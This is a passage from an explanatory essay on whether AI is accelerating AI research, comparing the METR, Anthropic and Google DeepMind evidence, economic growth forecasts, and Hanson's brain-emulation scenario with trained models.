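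1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If the growth of training compute hasn't changed, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast as before to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the amount of work has to rise by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
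3. Each new improvement is harder to find than the last, so the gain has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra puts it at perhaps ten times by now.

Anthropic's employees say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits her estimate. But the software developers METR studied thought AI was helping them when it was slowing them down, so the employees' reports add only a little support.

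If Cotra is right, ten times as much research labour has only doubled the speed of progress, because experiments still need chips and training compute is still growing at the same rate. Machine workers in other industries could face similar bottlenecks, for example if they had to wait for buildings or laboratory results.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, doubts that AI deserves 80 percent of the credit. He uses this relationship:

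software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI made research labour ten times as productive and nothing else changed, software would improve about 3.5 times as fast. If a company also gave its researchers ten times the computing power for experiments, its software would improve ten times as fast. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers had become this productive would have a strong incentive to buy the extra computing power, and that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration once that computing power is counted.

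This affects whether progress can keep accelerating. Each new model could add research labour almost immediately, but adding computing power requires factories, electricity and money. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

### Why Google reported something different

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

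Both reports could be correct, since the two companies may use AI differently in their research. They also measured different things.

- **The models.** METR included models that Anthropic hadn't released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single step up, after which progress went on at its old rate. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other companies' models.
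- **The starting point.** Epoch AI finds that progress sped up on several measures at about the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. A company that compares its recent progress with a period that was already fast will find less acceleration.
- **The tasks.** METR's finding is about tasks with clear answers, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. An index with more open-ended tasks could rise steadily while one based on programming and mathematics accelerated.
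- **The credit.** A company that buys more computing power because AI has made its researchers more productive could attribute the result to either. Google DeepMind attributed its above-trend model partly to computing power, much as Tadepalli does for Anthropic.

Google DeepMind's account has also changed. The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains. He may have been describing something new, or the October report may have used a stricter standard for what counts as a significant speed-up.

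The public evidence for some acceleration at Anthropic seems fairly strong, and the evidence that it has spread across the industry is weaker. 

### Forecasts of growth

Forecasts based on the economy so far now look very different from those based on AI research. In Furman's most expansive case, data centre spending adds 0.7 percent to US GDP by the end of 2028. Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that productivity growth may rise further over the next several years, but they give no figures. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration would bring superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

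Neither kind of forecast can replace the other. Furman leaves out productivity, so his figures would miss the effect that matters most for long-run growth. Cotra extrapolates AI's abilities, and translating those into GDP requires assumptions about robots, energy and how easily machines can replace people. Karger and colleagues surveyed experts and found that they disagreed much more about this translation than about how fast AI would improve.

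Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Productivity has brought no comparable surprise. Someone who correctly predicted the rise in the Remote Labor Index would have been wrong to expect output to follow within months.

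### Brain emulation and the route Hanson expected

Machine intelligence has come from training computer programs, not from scanning and copying brains as Hanson expected. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a program until it predicts text well, then train it further on tasks and on people's judgments of its answers.

Emulation is still far from producing a worker. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a wiring map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with recordings from about 75,000 neurons there while the mouse watched videos. A whole mouse brain is about 500 times as large. Researchers have mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons, but a human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Besides a map, Hanson's method requires knowing how each type of cell behaves.

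Computing power has advanced the fastest of his three requirements. AI developers have bought most of it, and they found a use for it that didn't require the scans or the cell models.

Much of his economic argument holds for trained models as well as ems. Companies can copy trained models as cheaply as they could copy ems, and his point about labour's large share of income applies to both. He was also right that engineers could build a working mind without understanding how it thinks, since developers only partly understand the models they train.

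Hanson's argument for fast growth is in one respect stronger for trained models than for ems. It relies on the falling price of computers, and an em could get cheaper only as fast as the computers it ran on, unless somebody found a simpler way to model the brain. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times as efficient every year. If chips' computing per dollar also doubles every two years, the cost of running an AI system of fixed ability falls by about 76 percent a year. If the cost of machine workers fell that fast, the economy would double in about five months instead of 18 under Hanson's formula. This assumes that the machines can do every job and that robot bodies get cheaper just as fast, and the second assumption is surely wrong.

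His case for a sudden takeover of jobs has held up less well, because it relied on ems being about as good as people at nearly everything, and trained models are not.

The difference between brain emulations and trained models is clearest in physical work. An emulation of a plumber's brain would already know how to use a wrench and would need only a robot body good enough to hold one. A trained model also has to learn the skill, from data that developers are still collecting.
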